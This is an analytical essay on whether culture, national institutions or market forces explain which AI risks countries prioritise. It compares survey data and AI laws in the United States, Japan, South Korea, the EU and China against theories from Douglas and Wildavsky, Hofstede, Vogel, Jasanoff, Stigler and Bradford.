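# Do culture and national institutions, or market forces, decide which AI risks a society puts first?

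## Culture, institutions and market forces as explanations

Governments began to publish plans and rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in the second half of the 2010s, and they have never agreed on which of its dangers to deal with first. European law gives considerable weight to discrimination and other threats to individual rights. Chinese rules pay close attention to how AI affects public information, while American politicians often talk about staying ahead of China. Scholars usually explain these differences by a country's values, its system of government, or the commercial interests at stake. Few would deny that all three play some part, but scholars disagree about how much each one matters, and the evidence makes this hard to settle.

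Greater public worry about AI does not necessarily lead to tougher national laws. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited, compared with 28% of Japanese. Yet as of early December 2026, neither country's national government has a comprehensive AI law with penalties.

Several safety bills were before the US Congress in September, but none had the support to move forward, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). They were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Japan has an AI law, the AI Promotion Act of May 2025, but it contains no penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* explains that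 the only direct duty the law places on businesses is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. Japan may soon add penalties. A government panel outlined a bill to do so on 27 November 2026, but the government has yet to submit it to parliament, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

Only 16% of South Koreans are mainly concerned about AI, the lowest share in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. Yet South Korea is the only one of the three countries whose parliament has already passed a national AI law with fines.

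### What counts as a priority

An AI safety priority is a risk from AI that a society ranks above others in public opinion, in official documents, or in binding rules and spending. "Safety" here covers a lot more than accidents:

- loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it
- misuse, where people turn AI to cyberattacks, fraud or weapons
- discrimination and breaches of privacy
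- lost jobs
- emotional dependence on chatbots
- social disorder, which can mean anything from mass-produced falsehoods to speech that a government finds threatening
- national security, including the fear that a rival state will take the lead or that the country will come to depend on foreign suppliers

The kinds of AI risk overlap. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid is both misuse and a national security threat, and which ministry handles it may depend on the label an official picks.

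A priority can appear in public opinion without appearing anywhere else. Opinion surveys also reveal less about priorities than they seem to, because many measure general unease. If someone tells Pew that AI worries them more than it excites them, their answer doesn't show whether they fear losing their job or human extinction.

Official documents rank AI risks, or at least list them. The main type is the national AI strategy, a government's published plan for developing, using and governing AI. Many governments also issue soft law, meaning official guidelines that carry no legal penalty. Governments can list a risk in these documents with little expense or opposition, so the lists tend to be long and similar. Hard law, meaning binding rules that a regulator or court can enforce, costs money and provokes opposition, so it covers fewer risks. For example, the duties in Japan's draft revision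 of its AI law would fall on providers of powerful AI that someone could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). A Kyodo report relayed in Sina's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026) adds the danger of AI going out of control. Neither account mentions jobs or loneliness.

Whether national differences look small or large can therefore depend on whether a researcher compares the principles behind AI laws or the penalties in them. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the AI laws of Japan, South Korea and the EU and found that all three share the principles of transparency, fairness, accountability, safety and a focus on human beings. The penalties differ greatly. Japan's law has none, South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), and the top fines under the EU's AI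 Act run to €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover.

### The candidate causes

Culture means the values and norms that people in a society widely share and pass on over generations. Many studies compare respondents from different countries, such as Japan and the United States, and call any difference "cultural" without measuring culture, although the countries also differ in their legal systems, press, income levels and AI products.

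Institutions are the lasting rules and bodies through which a society makes decisions, such as its electoral system, courts, ministries and legal tradition. Market forces are companies' pursuit of profit and their lobbying, along with countries' competition for investment and a technological lead.

The three categories overlap. A habit of quiet consultation between ministries and companies could count as a norm or as an institution, and it also serves somebody's commercial interests. But the evidence for each should be different. Values should show up when researchers question people who have no stake in the outcome. Institutions should matter most where opinion either becomes law or fails to. Market forces should be visible in records of meetings, donations and investment.

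### Culture: which dangers a way of life selects

Nobody can calculate all the dangers they face, so people have to choose which ones to act on. In *Risk and Culture*, Douglas and Wildavsky (1982) asked why people guard against certain dangers and treat others as secondary. They argued that people make this choice in ways that defend the kind of society they want to live in, a view that became known as the cultural theory of risk.

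In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan describes two axes for classifying people's outlooks. "Group" is the degree to which people depend on one another. People fend for themselves and compete where group is weak, and share tasks and prize solidarity where it is strong. "Grid" is the degree to which rank, sex, age or office settles who may do what. Crossing the axes gives individualist, egalitarian, hierarchical and fatalist outlooks.

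According to the theory, calling an activity dangerous is a way to restrict it and to blame the people who do it, so a way of life grows stronger when its members see rule-breakers as a hazard to everyone. The theory also claims that individuals tend to adopt beliefs about risk that protect their own way of life. Each way of life therefore has what Douglas and Wildavsky called a "typical risk portfolio". Individualists dismiss the risks of industrial technology because taking them seriously would lead to limits on commerce. Hierarchists dismiss them because to warn about technology is also to accuse the people in charge. Egalitarians already see commerce as a source of injustice, so they find the warnings easy to believe.

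In its simplest form, cultural theory predicts that individualist societies will worry less about AI. A subtler version predicts that egalitarians will worry most about discrimination and corporate power, hierarchists about social disorder and threats to the state, and individualists about government surveillance. This version is more interesting but also easier to fit to the evidence after the fact, since almost any AI risk can be described as a threat to almost any way of life.

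These outlooks have been difficult to measure. Wildavsky's student Karl Dake ran the first tests, using surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents that were not designed for the purpose. He scored each outlook on its own scale, but later researchers found that people's answers to the questions within a scale were often inconsistent. They also found people who scored high on competing outlooks, for whom the theory makes no definite prediction. Kahan and his collaborators replaced the separate scales with two continuous ones, which together give each respondent a single position. In American samples, answers within each of the two scales are more consistent, with Cronbach's alpha (a statistic that approaches 1 when answers move together) above 0.70.

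The theory has two remaining problems when applied to countries. First, some of the questions are already close to policy views. One is whether government regulations are "almost always a waste of everyone's time and money", and people who agree with that will unsurprisingly also oppose regulating a particular technology. Second, the tests Kahan describes mostly compare Americans with one another, and a theory that explains disagreement about AI within a country does not necessarily explain differences between countries.

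### Culture: national scores

The other cultural tradition starts from countries. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede built his first dimensions of national culture from surveys of IBM employees, mostly around 1970. Two of them often come up in research on AI. Individualism–collectivism measures how far people in a country put personal goals before those of their group. Uncertainty avoidance measures how uncomfortable they are with ambiguous or unpredictable situations.

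Uncertainty avoidance gives the most direct prediction about AI. A country that dislikes ambiguity should worry more about an unpredictable technology, want clear rules early and favor the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious possible harm may justify regulation before it is proved. Hofstede's scores are 92 for Japan, 85 for South Korea and 46 for the United States, so the Japanese and South Koreans should be far more worried than Americans, but Pew found that Americans were more worried.

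Hofstede insisted that discomfort with ambiguity differs from fear of danger, and that people who score high on uncertainty avoidance may accept familiar risks quite happily. On that reading, a Japanese company would want to know exactly what the ministry expects, and a detailed guideline without a fine might be enough. But this defence makes the theory much weaker, because both strict law and soft law would then fit a high score.

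The famous gap in individualism between America and Japan may be mostly an error. In *Individualism–Collectivism*, a study of 102 countries and territories, Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues re-examined Hofstede's scores and built a new index. According to the University of Sussex's summary, *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes*, the old scores overstated individualism in the English-speaking West by 27 points and collectivism in East Asia by 22. Hofstede put the United States at 91 and Japan at 46, a gap of 45. The two corrections add up to 49, enough to erase that gap, though they are regional averages and may not fit these two countries exactly. An index from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, based on attitudes to personal freedom, tolerance and equality, has the two countries nearly tied.

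| Country | Individualism (Hofstede) | Individualism (Institute for Futures Studies) | Uncertainty avoidance (Hofstede) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 62 | 46 |
| Japan | 46 | 60 | 92 |
| Germany | 67 | 68 | 65 |
| China | 20 | 49 | 30 |
| South Korea | 18 | 48 | 85 |

The Culture Factor, the consultancy that sells Hofstede's model, changed its individualism scores in 2023 because of mounting concern about old and unrepresentative data, according to *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism*. The American score fell so much that the company's *Frequently asked questions* has an entry about it. *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*, on Hofstede's own website, criticizes the replacement data for giving "counter-intuitive results". Claims that Americans fear AI because they are individualists, or that Japanese welcome it because they are collectivists,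 may therefore depend on which scores the writer used.

### Institutions: how a country turns worry into rules

Institutional theories can explain why two countries would adopt different laws even if their publics and technology were the same. In *National Styles of Regulation* (1986), the political scientist David Vogel compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States. British inspectors negotiated with companies case by case and seldom prosecuted. American agencies wrote detailed standards and fought over them in court. The two countries made roughly equal progress against pollution, but American companies resented their regulators much more.

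Vogel's account is mainly about the form of regulation and less about which risk comes first. If it holds for AI, a country would regulate AI much as it regulated chemicals or cars. Japan, where ministries have long steered companies with informal guidance, would produce guidelines. The United States would produce strict statutes and lawsuits, but Congress has not passed the statutes. A defender of the theory could point to the courts or the states. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the states were pressing on with their own AI rules in September 2026. The lack of a federal law still needs explaining, and one obvious reason may be that an American bill can be blocked at many points. It has to get through committees, two chambers and a president, and Donald Trump has opposed restrictions on AI companies. Japan's cabinet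 normally drafts its own bills and has the majority to pass them.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, studied an earlier step, which is how a public comes to accept an expert claim as true. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), she compared the politics of biotechnology in Britain, Germany and the United States, and called a society's settled ways of testing the knowledge behind public decisions its "civic epistemology". Americans have rival experts challenge each other openly in hearings and courtrooms, and trust the claims that hold up. The British put more trust in individuals with a record of public service, and Germans in committees that include people from every relevant point of view.

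Her argument applies most to risks that nobody can yet count. Discrimination can be documented with statistics, but claims about losing control of future AI systems rest heavily on the word of specialists. Where a trusted committee endorses such a claim, it can enter official policy with little public dispute. In the United States it becomes a public fight. Roll Call reports that technology companies gave dire warnings in September 2026, that the Speaker of the House called the fear of human extinction overstated, and that the president called the issue a "hoax". Cultural theorists also study trust in institutions. In *Cultural Theory and Risk*, Tansey and O'Riordan use worldviews to explain why groups trust or distrust those that regulate risk.

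*Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), edited by the political economists Peter Hall and David Soskice, focuses on companies rather than government. In liberal market economies such as the United States, companies deal with workers, investors and one another through contracts and competition. In coordinated market economies such as Germany and Japan, they rely more on industry associations, long-term employment and lenders who will wait for returns. The institutions in each system support one another, so a country cannot easily replace just one of them.

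On this theory, coordinated economies would settle AI rules through industry associations and ministries, and would try to keep experienced workers employed as the technology changes. Liberal economies would let companies move first and leave courts to deal with any harm. Japan's reliance on voluntary business initiatives fits well. But Germany is the textbook coordinated economy, and companies there now operate under the heaviest AI fines of any country mentioned so far. The usual reply is that the EU made those rules, which is fair, but it also means that the type of capitalism did not decide the matter.

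### Market forces: who pays, and who might leave

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want. He reasoned that a rule worth millions to a handful of companies may cost each member of the public only a few cents, so the companies hire lobbyists while most people have little reason to get involved. Economists use the term regulatory capture for the result, in which the regulator ends up serving the industry it regulates.

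Capture, as Stigler described it, can produce strict rules as well as weak ones, though people often read him as predicting weak rules. His list of what industries want from the state included subsidies and barriers against new competitors, and a strict rule that only large companies can afford to follow is such a barrier. An AI industry might lobby to stay free of regulation, or its biggest members might lobby for expensive safety tests. Either would fit his theory, so the strictness of a law is not evidence for or against capture. A researcher has to find out who asked for the rule and who gained from it.

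Regulatory competition happens between countries, whereas capture happens within one. Because companies and investment can move, each government may loosen its rules a little to attract business from the others. Japan's AI law partly reflects this pressure. The Future of Privacy Forum traces the Act to Japan's low AI adoption and investment (one ranking put the country 12th in the world for private AI investment) and to the government's ambition to make Japan the "most AI-friendly country". A government with that ambition treats falling behind as a risk in its own right, and can put it ahead of the risks that AI creates.

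Competition can also push standards up. The main example is what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect, in which companies worldwide follow EU rules though no treaty obliges them to. In her account, the effect requires five conditions. The market has to be too large to give up, and the regulator has to be able to enforce its rules and willing to make them strict. The rules have to apply to something that cannot move elsewhere, such as European consumers, unlike capital. Finally, making one version of a product for everyone has to be cheaper for a company than making a separate one for Europe.

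AI meets the last condition only in some cases, because a developer can switch off a feature for European users or launch it there later. In the Future of Privacy Forum comparison, both market predictions remain possible: companies may move development to places with light rules, or buyers everywhere may come to want "EU-compliant" AI as a mark of trust.

| Explanation | What should follow for AI | What would count against it |
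|---|---|---|
| Cultural theory of risk (Douglas and Wildavsky) | People rank first the AI risks that threaten their way of life | Worldviews do not match the risks people rank first |
| Uncertainty avoidance (Hofstede) | High-scoring countries worry more and want clear rules early | High-scoring countries worry less or leave the rules vague |
| National styles (Vogel) | A country regulates AI as it has regulated other hazards | A country drops its usual style for AI |
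| Civic epistemology (Jasanoff) | Governments act on risks that locally trusted experts endorse | One expert warning moves every government equally |
| Varieties of capitalism (Hall and Soskice) | Germany and Japan coordinate through associations; the United States leaves more to contracts and courts | Type of economy and type of rule do not match |
| Capture (Stigler) | Rules suit the best-organised companies | Governments impose costly rules on a united industry |
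| Regulatory competition | Countries short of AI investment keep rules light | They tighten rules while investment still lags |
| Brussels effect (Bradford) | Companies apply EU rules worldwide | Companies build separate European versions or stay away |

### Bradford's three models

Bradford also produced the field's most popular classification. *Digital Empires* (2023) describes a market-driven American model of digital regulation, a rights-driven European one and a state-driven Chinese one. Other researchers reach much the same classification. Du (2025) coded official texts from 2017 to 2024 for a doctoral dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, and found a rights-based EU, a market-driven United States and a state-centric China, where binding legislation made up 37.9% of the coded references to regulatory approaches.

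The map is a useful description, but it does not explain why each country is where it is. The label "market-driven" would fit the United States whether the cause was public distrust of government, Congress's inability to pass bills, or technology companies' spending to get the policies they wanted. The map also has no obvious place for Japan or South Korea.

Some authors infer the cause of a policy from the policy itself. *National Values Matter for AI* (Kawaguchi, 2025) attributes the American approach to a strong trust in laissez-faire, the European one to the EU's wish to lead on fundamental rights, and the Chinese one to the protection of communist ideology. This may be right, but if the chief evidence that Americans believe in laissez-faire is that their government does not regulate, the explanation is circular. It needs separate evidence about values, and the evidence there is points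 the other way. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI. A belief in laissez-faire among members of Congress or their donors might still explain the policy, but that would not be a culture the whole country shares.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Culture, institutions and market forces can often each explain the same piece of evidence. Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". A cultural theorist can read this as American individualism, an economist can point to the competition with China, and a student of Congress can point to the Speaker's great influence over which bills reach a vote. The Future of Privacy Forum's account of Japan's law also supports all three explanations. It mentions the high value Japanese companies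 place on reputation, a type of "reasonable efforts" duty that is common in Japanese legislation, and the shortage of investment. The law itself does not show how much each factor contributed.

Even when more countries are compared, the effects of culture, institutions and markets are hard to separate because the three tend to vary together. Individualist countries tend to be rich, and rich countries tend to be democracies with more AI companies. Part of this overlap comes from how individualism is measured. In *A revision of Hofstede’s individualism-collectivism dimension*, Minkov, Dutt and colleagues (2017) built their index from 52,974 respondents in 56 countries by first asking what separates rich societies from developing ones, so it is hard to see how the index could show that culture matters apart from wealth. Comparing China with Japan is also difficult, because they differ in political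 system, individualism score and the scale of their AI industries.

There are also very few cases to compare. A linear equation with a constant and four explanatory variables will normally fit the strictness of AI rules in the United States, the EU, China, Japan and South Korea perfectly, whatever the variables are. Individualism, legal tradition, industry size and type of government would fit, but so would four variables unrelated to AI policy, such as rainfall. Counting the EU's 27 members separately adds less information than their number suggests, because they share one AI Act.

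The cases are also not independent. In 1889 the Victorian scientist Francis Galton objected to a study of marriage customs across hundreds of societies on the grounds that, if some had borrowed the custom from their neighbours, they were not separate pieces of evidence. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. Governments often borrow AI policy from one another. South Korea's rules for "high-impact" systems resemble the EU's rules for "high-risk" ones, and the AI laws of Japan, South Korea and the EU all draw on principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and from the G7's Hiroshima process. Du found that emphasis on regulation rose between 2017 and 2024 in every region studied, and differences in national values cannot explain that shared rise.

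Another question is which cause comes first. *An Outline of the Cultural Theory of Risk* (Thompson, 1980) is one of a set of papers meant to explain why public support moves from one institutional arrangement to another. If culture causes these shifts, it acts partly through institutions, and a study that holds institutions constant will miss some of its effect. *Balancing Innovation and Values* (Dutta, 2026) explains the EU's AI Act with both cultural theory and historical institutionalism, the view that earlier decisions narrow later ones. Combining the two is sensible, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

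The law can also affect how much people worry. Americans may worry about AI partly because nobody regulates it, or because they doubt that anyone will regulate it well. Among Americans, 44% trust their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47% do not. Either explanation would make the combination of high worry and weak law less puzzling.

### What comparison can still do

One partial remedy is the most-similar comparison, which takes countries alike in most respects and tests their few differences as causes. Japan and South Korea make a good pair because both are rich East Asian democracies and American allies, with high uncertainty avoidance and comprehensive data protection laws. South Korea's parliament passed an AI law in December 2024, and Japan's passed one in May 2025. Only South Korea's law has duties for high-impact systems and fines, though the fines are small. Traits the two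 countries share, such as East Asian culture and high uncertainty avoidance, cannot by themselves explain that difference.

Several possible explanations remain. South Korea has a president and Japan a prime minister, their technology industries differ, and the Institute for Futures Studies puts them 12 points apart on individualism. No two countries differ in only one way. Comparing places within one country can rule out more explanations. American states share a federal government and the same big AI companies, so when two states pass different AI laws, most of the difference must come from local politics, local values and the industry's local importance.

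The other remedy is to follow one country over time. National values change slowly, as The Culture Factor's *The maps of the 6-D Model of National Culture* notes, so when policy reverses within a few years, something that changes faster must have caused it. Vogel's later book, *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), gives the classic case. From about 1960 to 1990 the United States was often stricter than Europe about health and environmental risks, but after 1990 Europe was often stricter. If national character explained American caution in 1980, it would also have to explain why that caution later disappeared. Vogel pointed instead to shifts in public pressure, in the views of influential officials and in the standard of proof that policymakers demanded.

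Japan changed course even faster. Its parliament passed an AI law without penalties in May 2025, and 18 months later a government panel was outlining them. Jiji Press links the new bill to a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Culture may still have shaped Japan's response, which looks much like its old habit of giving guidance backed by a threat. Under the draft, a company would be punished only for failing to report or disobeying an order, and Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) notes that the government could also make recommendations.

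A stronger test combines the two remedies by comparing how different countries react to the same shock. American lawmakers also worried about AI and cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026, but they have not passed a law. If a cultural preference for voluntary cooperation had decided the matter, Japan should have been slower than the United States to turn to penalties. An institutional explanation fits better, because a Japanese cabinet can advance a bill that an American president would block. A commercial explanation also fits better. According to Jiji Press, the drafters apparently had two American companies in mind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Strict rules for foreign suppliers burden Japanese companies fairly little, while the same rules in the United States would fall on domestic companies. The commercial explanation can be tested properly if a Japanese developer builds a model powerful enough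 for the rules to cover it and the government has to decide whether to enforce them.

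## What surveys show about public worry and trust

Most surveys that compare countries ask how people feel about AI in general, and Americans are usually far more worried than the Japanese or South Koreans. The size of the gap depends on the wording. Pew Research Center asked whether people were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Its headline figures count only those who were more concerned, so they leave out most people in Japan and South Korea, who said they were equally concerned and excited.

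| Answer (% of adults, Pew 2025) | United States | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 50 | 28 | 16 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38 | 55 | 61 |
| More excited than concerned | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Trust own country to regulate AI effectively | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Do not trust it | 47 | 39 | 29 |
| Not sure | 9 | 21 | 15 |

If we count everyone who is at least as concerned as excited about AI, the figures are 88% in the United States, 83% in Japan and 77% in South Korea, and the gap between Americans and Japanese falls from 22 points to 5. Part of the original gap may come from how people answer questionnaires rather than what they think about AI. In 1995 the psychologists Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the middle of rating scales more often than students in the United States and Canada,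 a habit that may well be cultural.

The gap between the United States and Japan is still large when the question is different. In its June 2026 AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that 64% of Americans and 31% of Japanese said AI products and services make them nervous. Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately, so respondents don't have to weigh one against the other. It also interviews people online in both countries, whereas Pew surveyed its Japanese respondents by phone and most of its American respondents online.

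Age doesn't explain the gap either. Older people tend to worry more, and Japan's population is older, which should raise its figure. In Pew's data, 38% of Japanese aged 50 and over are mainly concerned, compared with 14% of those under 35. The American figures are 54% and 47%, so even young Americans are more likely to be mainly concerned than older Japanese.

But few Japanese are enthusiastic about AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In Japan 70% felt worried, above the global figure of 61%, and only 37% felt excited. Just 28% were willing to trust AI systems, and only Finland had a lower share. The survey counted people as worried if they felt at least "moderately" so, the midpoint of a five-point scale, so the 70% probably includes many who would have chosen Pew's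 middle answer. Depending on the survey, 28%, 31% or 70% of Japanese are worried about AI, so the choice of survey can make Japan look calm or anxious.

Feelings about AI can also change quickly. The Melbourne team surveyed 17 countries in both 2022 and 2024. The share of Japanese willing to rely on AI systems fell from 43% to 21%. Excitement rose only in South Korea, from 57% to 75%. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so people in both countries were reacting to much the same technology. The culture that Japan and South Korea share cannot explain why only South Koreans grew more excited.

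### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Americans worry more about AI than the Japanese do, but similar shares trust their own country to regulate it (44% of Americans and 41% of Japanese), so distrust of regulators does little to explain the difference. Within Japan, however, 52% of people who are mainly excited about AI trust their country to regulate it, compared with 32% of those who are mainly concerned. Pew's figures don't show which attitude comes first.

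In the United States, trust depends heavily on party. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% trust the country to regulate AI effectively, almost the same share as in South Korea. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 36% do. This 18-point gap is larger than the one between Japan and South Korea. Pew also found that supporters of the governing party are more trusting in most of the countries it polled. The question therefore seems partly to measure whether people like the current government. If so, American trust should rise among Democrats and fall among Republicans when the presidency changes parties.

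Wording also affects how countries rank on trust. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites the 2025 wave of the Ipsos survey, in which only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest was 81%, in Singapore. In Pew's survey, people in five countries, including Japan, had less trust in their own country's regulation than Americans did, and trust was lowest in Greece, at 22%.

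Large majorities support AI regulation when the survey question includes no trade-off. In the 2025 Ipsos wave, 79% of people across 30 countries agreed that products and services using AI should have to disclose it. In the Melbourne study, 70% believed that AI needs regulation, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, and only 43% thought current rules were adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. These figures suggest wide demand for rules, but they reveal little about priorities because a person can support disclosure without giving anything up.

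A poll that Ipsos (2026) ran for Google did include a trade-off, asking whether advancing science, medicine and other fields mattered more than "protecting industries through regulation", to use Stanford HAI's label. Advancing these fields won by 70% to 30% in South Korea, 67% to 33% in Japan and only 53% to 44% in the United States. Google has an interest in the answer, and regulation might have drawn more support if the label had mentioned protecting people. Still, respondents in all three countries faced the same choice, and the Japanese and South Koreans were clearly more willing to put progress first, even though South Korea has the stricter national law.

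### Which risks worry people most

The Melbourne researchers also asked about 13 risks. The table shows the share of people who were at least moderately concerned about each one, and the share who had experienced or observed it.

| Risk from AI (% across 47 countries) | Concerned | Experienced or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 85 | 44 |
| Loss of human interaction | 83 | 55 |
| Misinformation or disinformation | 82 | 52 |
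| Loss of skills and dependency | 82 | 48 |
| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82 | 41 |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81 | 40 |
| Job loss | 80 | 42 |
| System failure | 79 | 46 |
| Harm to human rights | 79 | 34 |
| Inaccurate results | 77 | 54 |
| Unequal access to AI | 76 | 40 |
| Environmental impact | 69 | 34 |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68 | 31 |

Respondents rated each of the 13 risks separately, so they could call all of them serious, and many evidently did. Eleven of the risks fall within nine points of one another. Asking people to choose among the risks would probably produce bigger differences.

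National differences are surprisingly small. Average concern runs from 67% in China to 87% in Greece, and it is almost identical in advanced economies (79%) and emerging ones (78%). Cybersecurity or the loss of human contact ranks first in almost every country, and bias or environmental impact ranks last in all 47. If each culture selected its own dangers, as Douglas and Wildavsky argued, the order should vary more. One defence of their theory is that the list of risks is too general to show the differences. A hierarchist and an egalitarian might both tick "manipulation or harmful use", with the hierarchist thinking of foreign agitators and the egalitarian thinking of advertisers.

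Even Europeans rank bias low among AI risks, which suggests that the EU's focus on discrimination does not simply follow public priorities. Existing anti-discrimination law and the groups that campaign on the issue may explain that focus better than public opinion does.

Job loss ranked first, or tied for first, in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Their political systems differ widely, but the study classes all five as emerging economies, where people were more likely to have experienced or observed job loss from AI (46%, against 34% in advanced economies). Economic circumstances look like the simplest explanation, and they may also matter in the main comparison. Stanford HAI reports that 67% of Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60% of people in Japan and South Korea expect it to create more jobs than it destroys. Japan's workforce is shrinking and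 its large companies are slow to dismiss people, so Japanese workers have practical reasons to be less afraid of losing their jobs to AI.

Japan had one of the five lowest levels of concern about cybersecurity in the Melbourne study, yet AI-assisted cyberattacks moved the Japanese government towards penalties in November 2026. The survey is almost two years older than the draft bill, and the attacks may have changed people's minds since. Officials may also have acted on information that most of the public didn't have.

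The 13 risks do not include loss of control over AI systems; the closest is system failure. This gap is common in studies of public attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 such studies and found almost no mention of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can. Only 10.4% of the studies covered several countries. There is therefore little evidence on whether the Japanese fear losing control of AI more or less than Americans do, although both governments now discuss this danger.

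### Democracy and acceptance of AI

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used the Melbourne data to study political institutions. They took each country's score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines 60 indicators, and compared it with three national averages:

- acceptance, from one question about how far people accept or approve the use of AI
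- perceived trustworthiness, from nine questions about whether AI systems are accurate, safe and ethical
- trust, from seven questions about willingness to rely on AI and share information with it

They then ran four regressions for each average. The first used only the democracy score. The second added the share of women, average age, education and GDP per person. The third replaced those controls with AI literacy, meaning what people know about AI, how well they think they can use it and whether they have had training. The fourth included all of these variables. The table shows the change in each average associated with a one-point increase in the democracy score.

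| Controls | Acceptance | Trustworthiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Demographics, education and income | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | −0.068 | −0.051 |
| All of these | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

People in more democratic countries accept and trust AI less. Much of this association disappears once the regressions control for other differences between countries. With all the controls, it remains statistically significant for acceptance and trustworthiness, but not for trust.

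The remaining effect is small. A rise of five points on the index, roughly the distance from a mixed regime or flawed democracy to a full democracy, goes with a drop of 0.23 points (5 × −0.046) on an acceptance question with five possible answers. Given the standard error of 0.018, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.41. The United States, Japan and South Korea are within a point of one another on the index, so the same calculation predicts differences in acceptance of less than 0.05 between them. Democracy therefore hardly helps to explain why Americans worry more than the Japanese.

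To check whether a few unusual countries produced the result, Kiss and Rosa-García removed China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and the association persisted. They also replaced the 2024 democracy scores with those for 2017, before the AI boom, and got similar results. AI's effects on politics are therefore unlikely to explain the association. But something older, such as a country's history of economic growth, could have shaped both its institutions and its people's attitudes to technology.

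In their most relevant check, they added an index of individualism–collectivism. More democratic countries still had lower acceptance and perceived trustworthiness, which suggests that the link with democracy doesn't simply reflect individualism. But the index doesn't cover all 47 countries, and the missing ones are not a random selection. Individualism is also only one part of culture, and the Democracy Index doesn't measure only institutions, because "political culture" is one of its five components.

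The authors suggest that people who live under secretive governments get used to unexplained decisions, and so mind less when a machine makes them. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Respondents in authoritarian countries may also hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. The online survey's samples were unrepresentative in some countries, such as Nigeria, where respondents were more urban and educated than the population. The full regressions use 11 explanatory variables for 47 countries, so replacing a few countries could change the estimates a good deal.

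Whether people accept AI is also a separate question from which AI risks they put first. A person can welcome AI in hospitals and still want the government to deal with cyberattacks before anything else.

### Uncertainty avoidance in Europe

*Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) tested the prediction that uncertainty avoidance leads people to want rules. It used Eurobarometer answers from 7,855 people in ten European countries, collected in November 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scores for these countries range from 23 in Denmark to 93 in Poland.

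Respondents picked their concerns about AI from a list, and the researchers analysed three of them. 50% of respondents feared situations where it is unclear who is responsible, 44% feared discrimination, and 39% feared a lack of accountability, defined as having nobody to complain to when something goes wrong. When asked which statement about how to make AI ethical they agreed with most, 58% chose public policy intervention, while 18% thought industry could handle the matter itself.

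Wilczek and colleagues also found an indirect effect, in which culture changes a fear and the fear changes what people want from government. People in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance were more likely to fear a lack of accountability, and people with that fear had 38% higher odds of wanting government intervention and lower odds of favouring self-regulation. Fear of unclear responsibility was also more common in these countries, but people with that fear were more likely to support both government action and self-regulation.

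This is a sensible account of how a cultural trait could affect policy preferences, but the overall result doesn't support the prediction. People in countries with high uncertainty avoidance were no more likely than people elsewhere to want government regulation, and they were more likely to prefer self-regulation. Adding the fear about accountability to the regression barely changed the estimate for government regulation, so the indirect effect through this fear must be very small.

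Fear of discrimination had the strongest link with wanting government action. People who feared it had about twice the odds of choosing public intervention, yet this fear had no significant relationship with uncertainty avoidance. The strong demand for intervention among people who fear discrimination may help to explain why the risk is so prominent in European law, even though it ranks low in the Melbourne survey.

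The study also contains much less information than its 7,855 respondents would suggest, because uncertainty avoidance has only one value for each of the ten countries. The researchers also controlled for each country's type of media system, which sorted the countries into pairs. Their estimates therefore depend on comparing Germany with Austria, Denmark with Sweden, France with Italy, and the Czech Republic with Poland. The fifth pair, Ireland and Britain, adds nothing because both countries score 35. Any other difference between Poles and Czechs could look like an effect of uncertainty avoidance.

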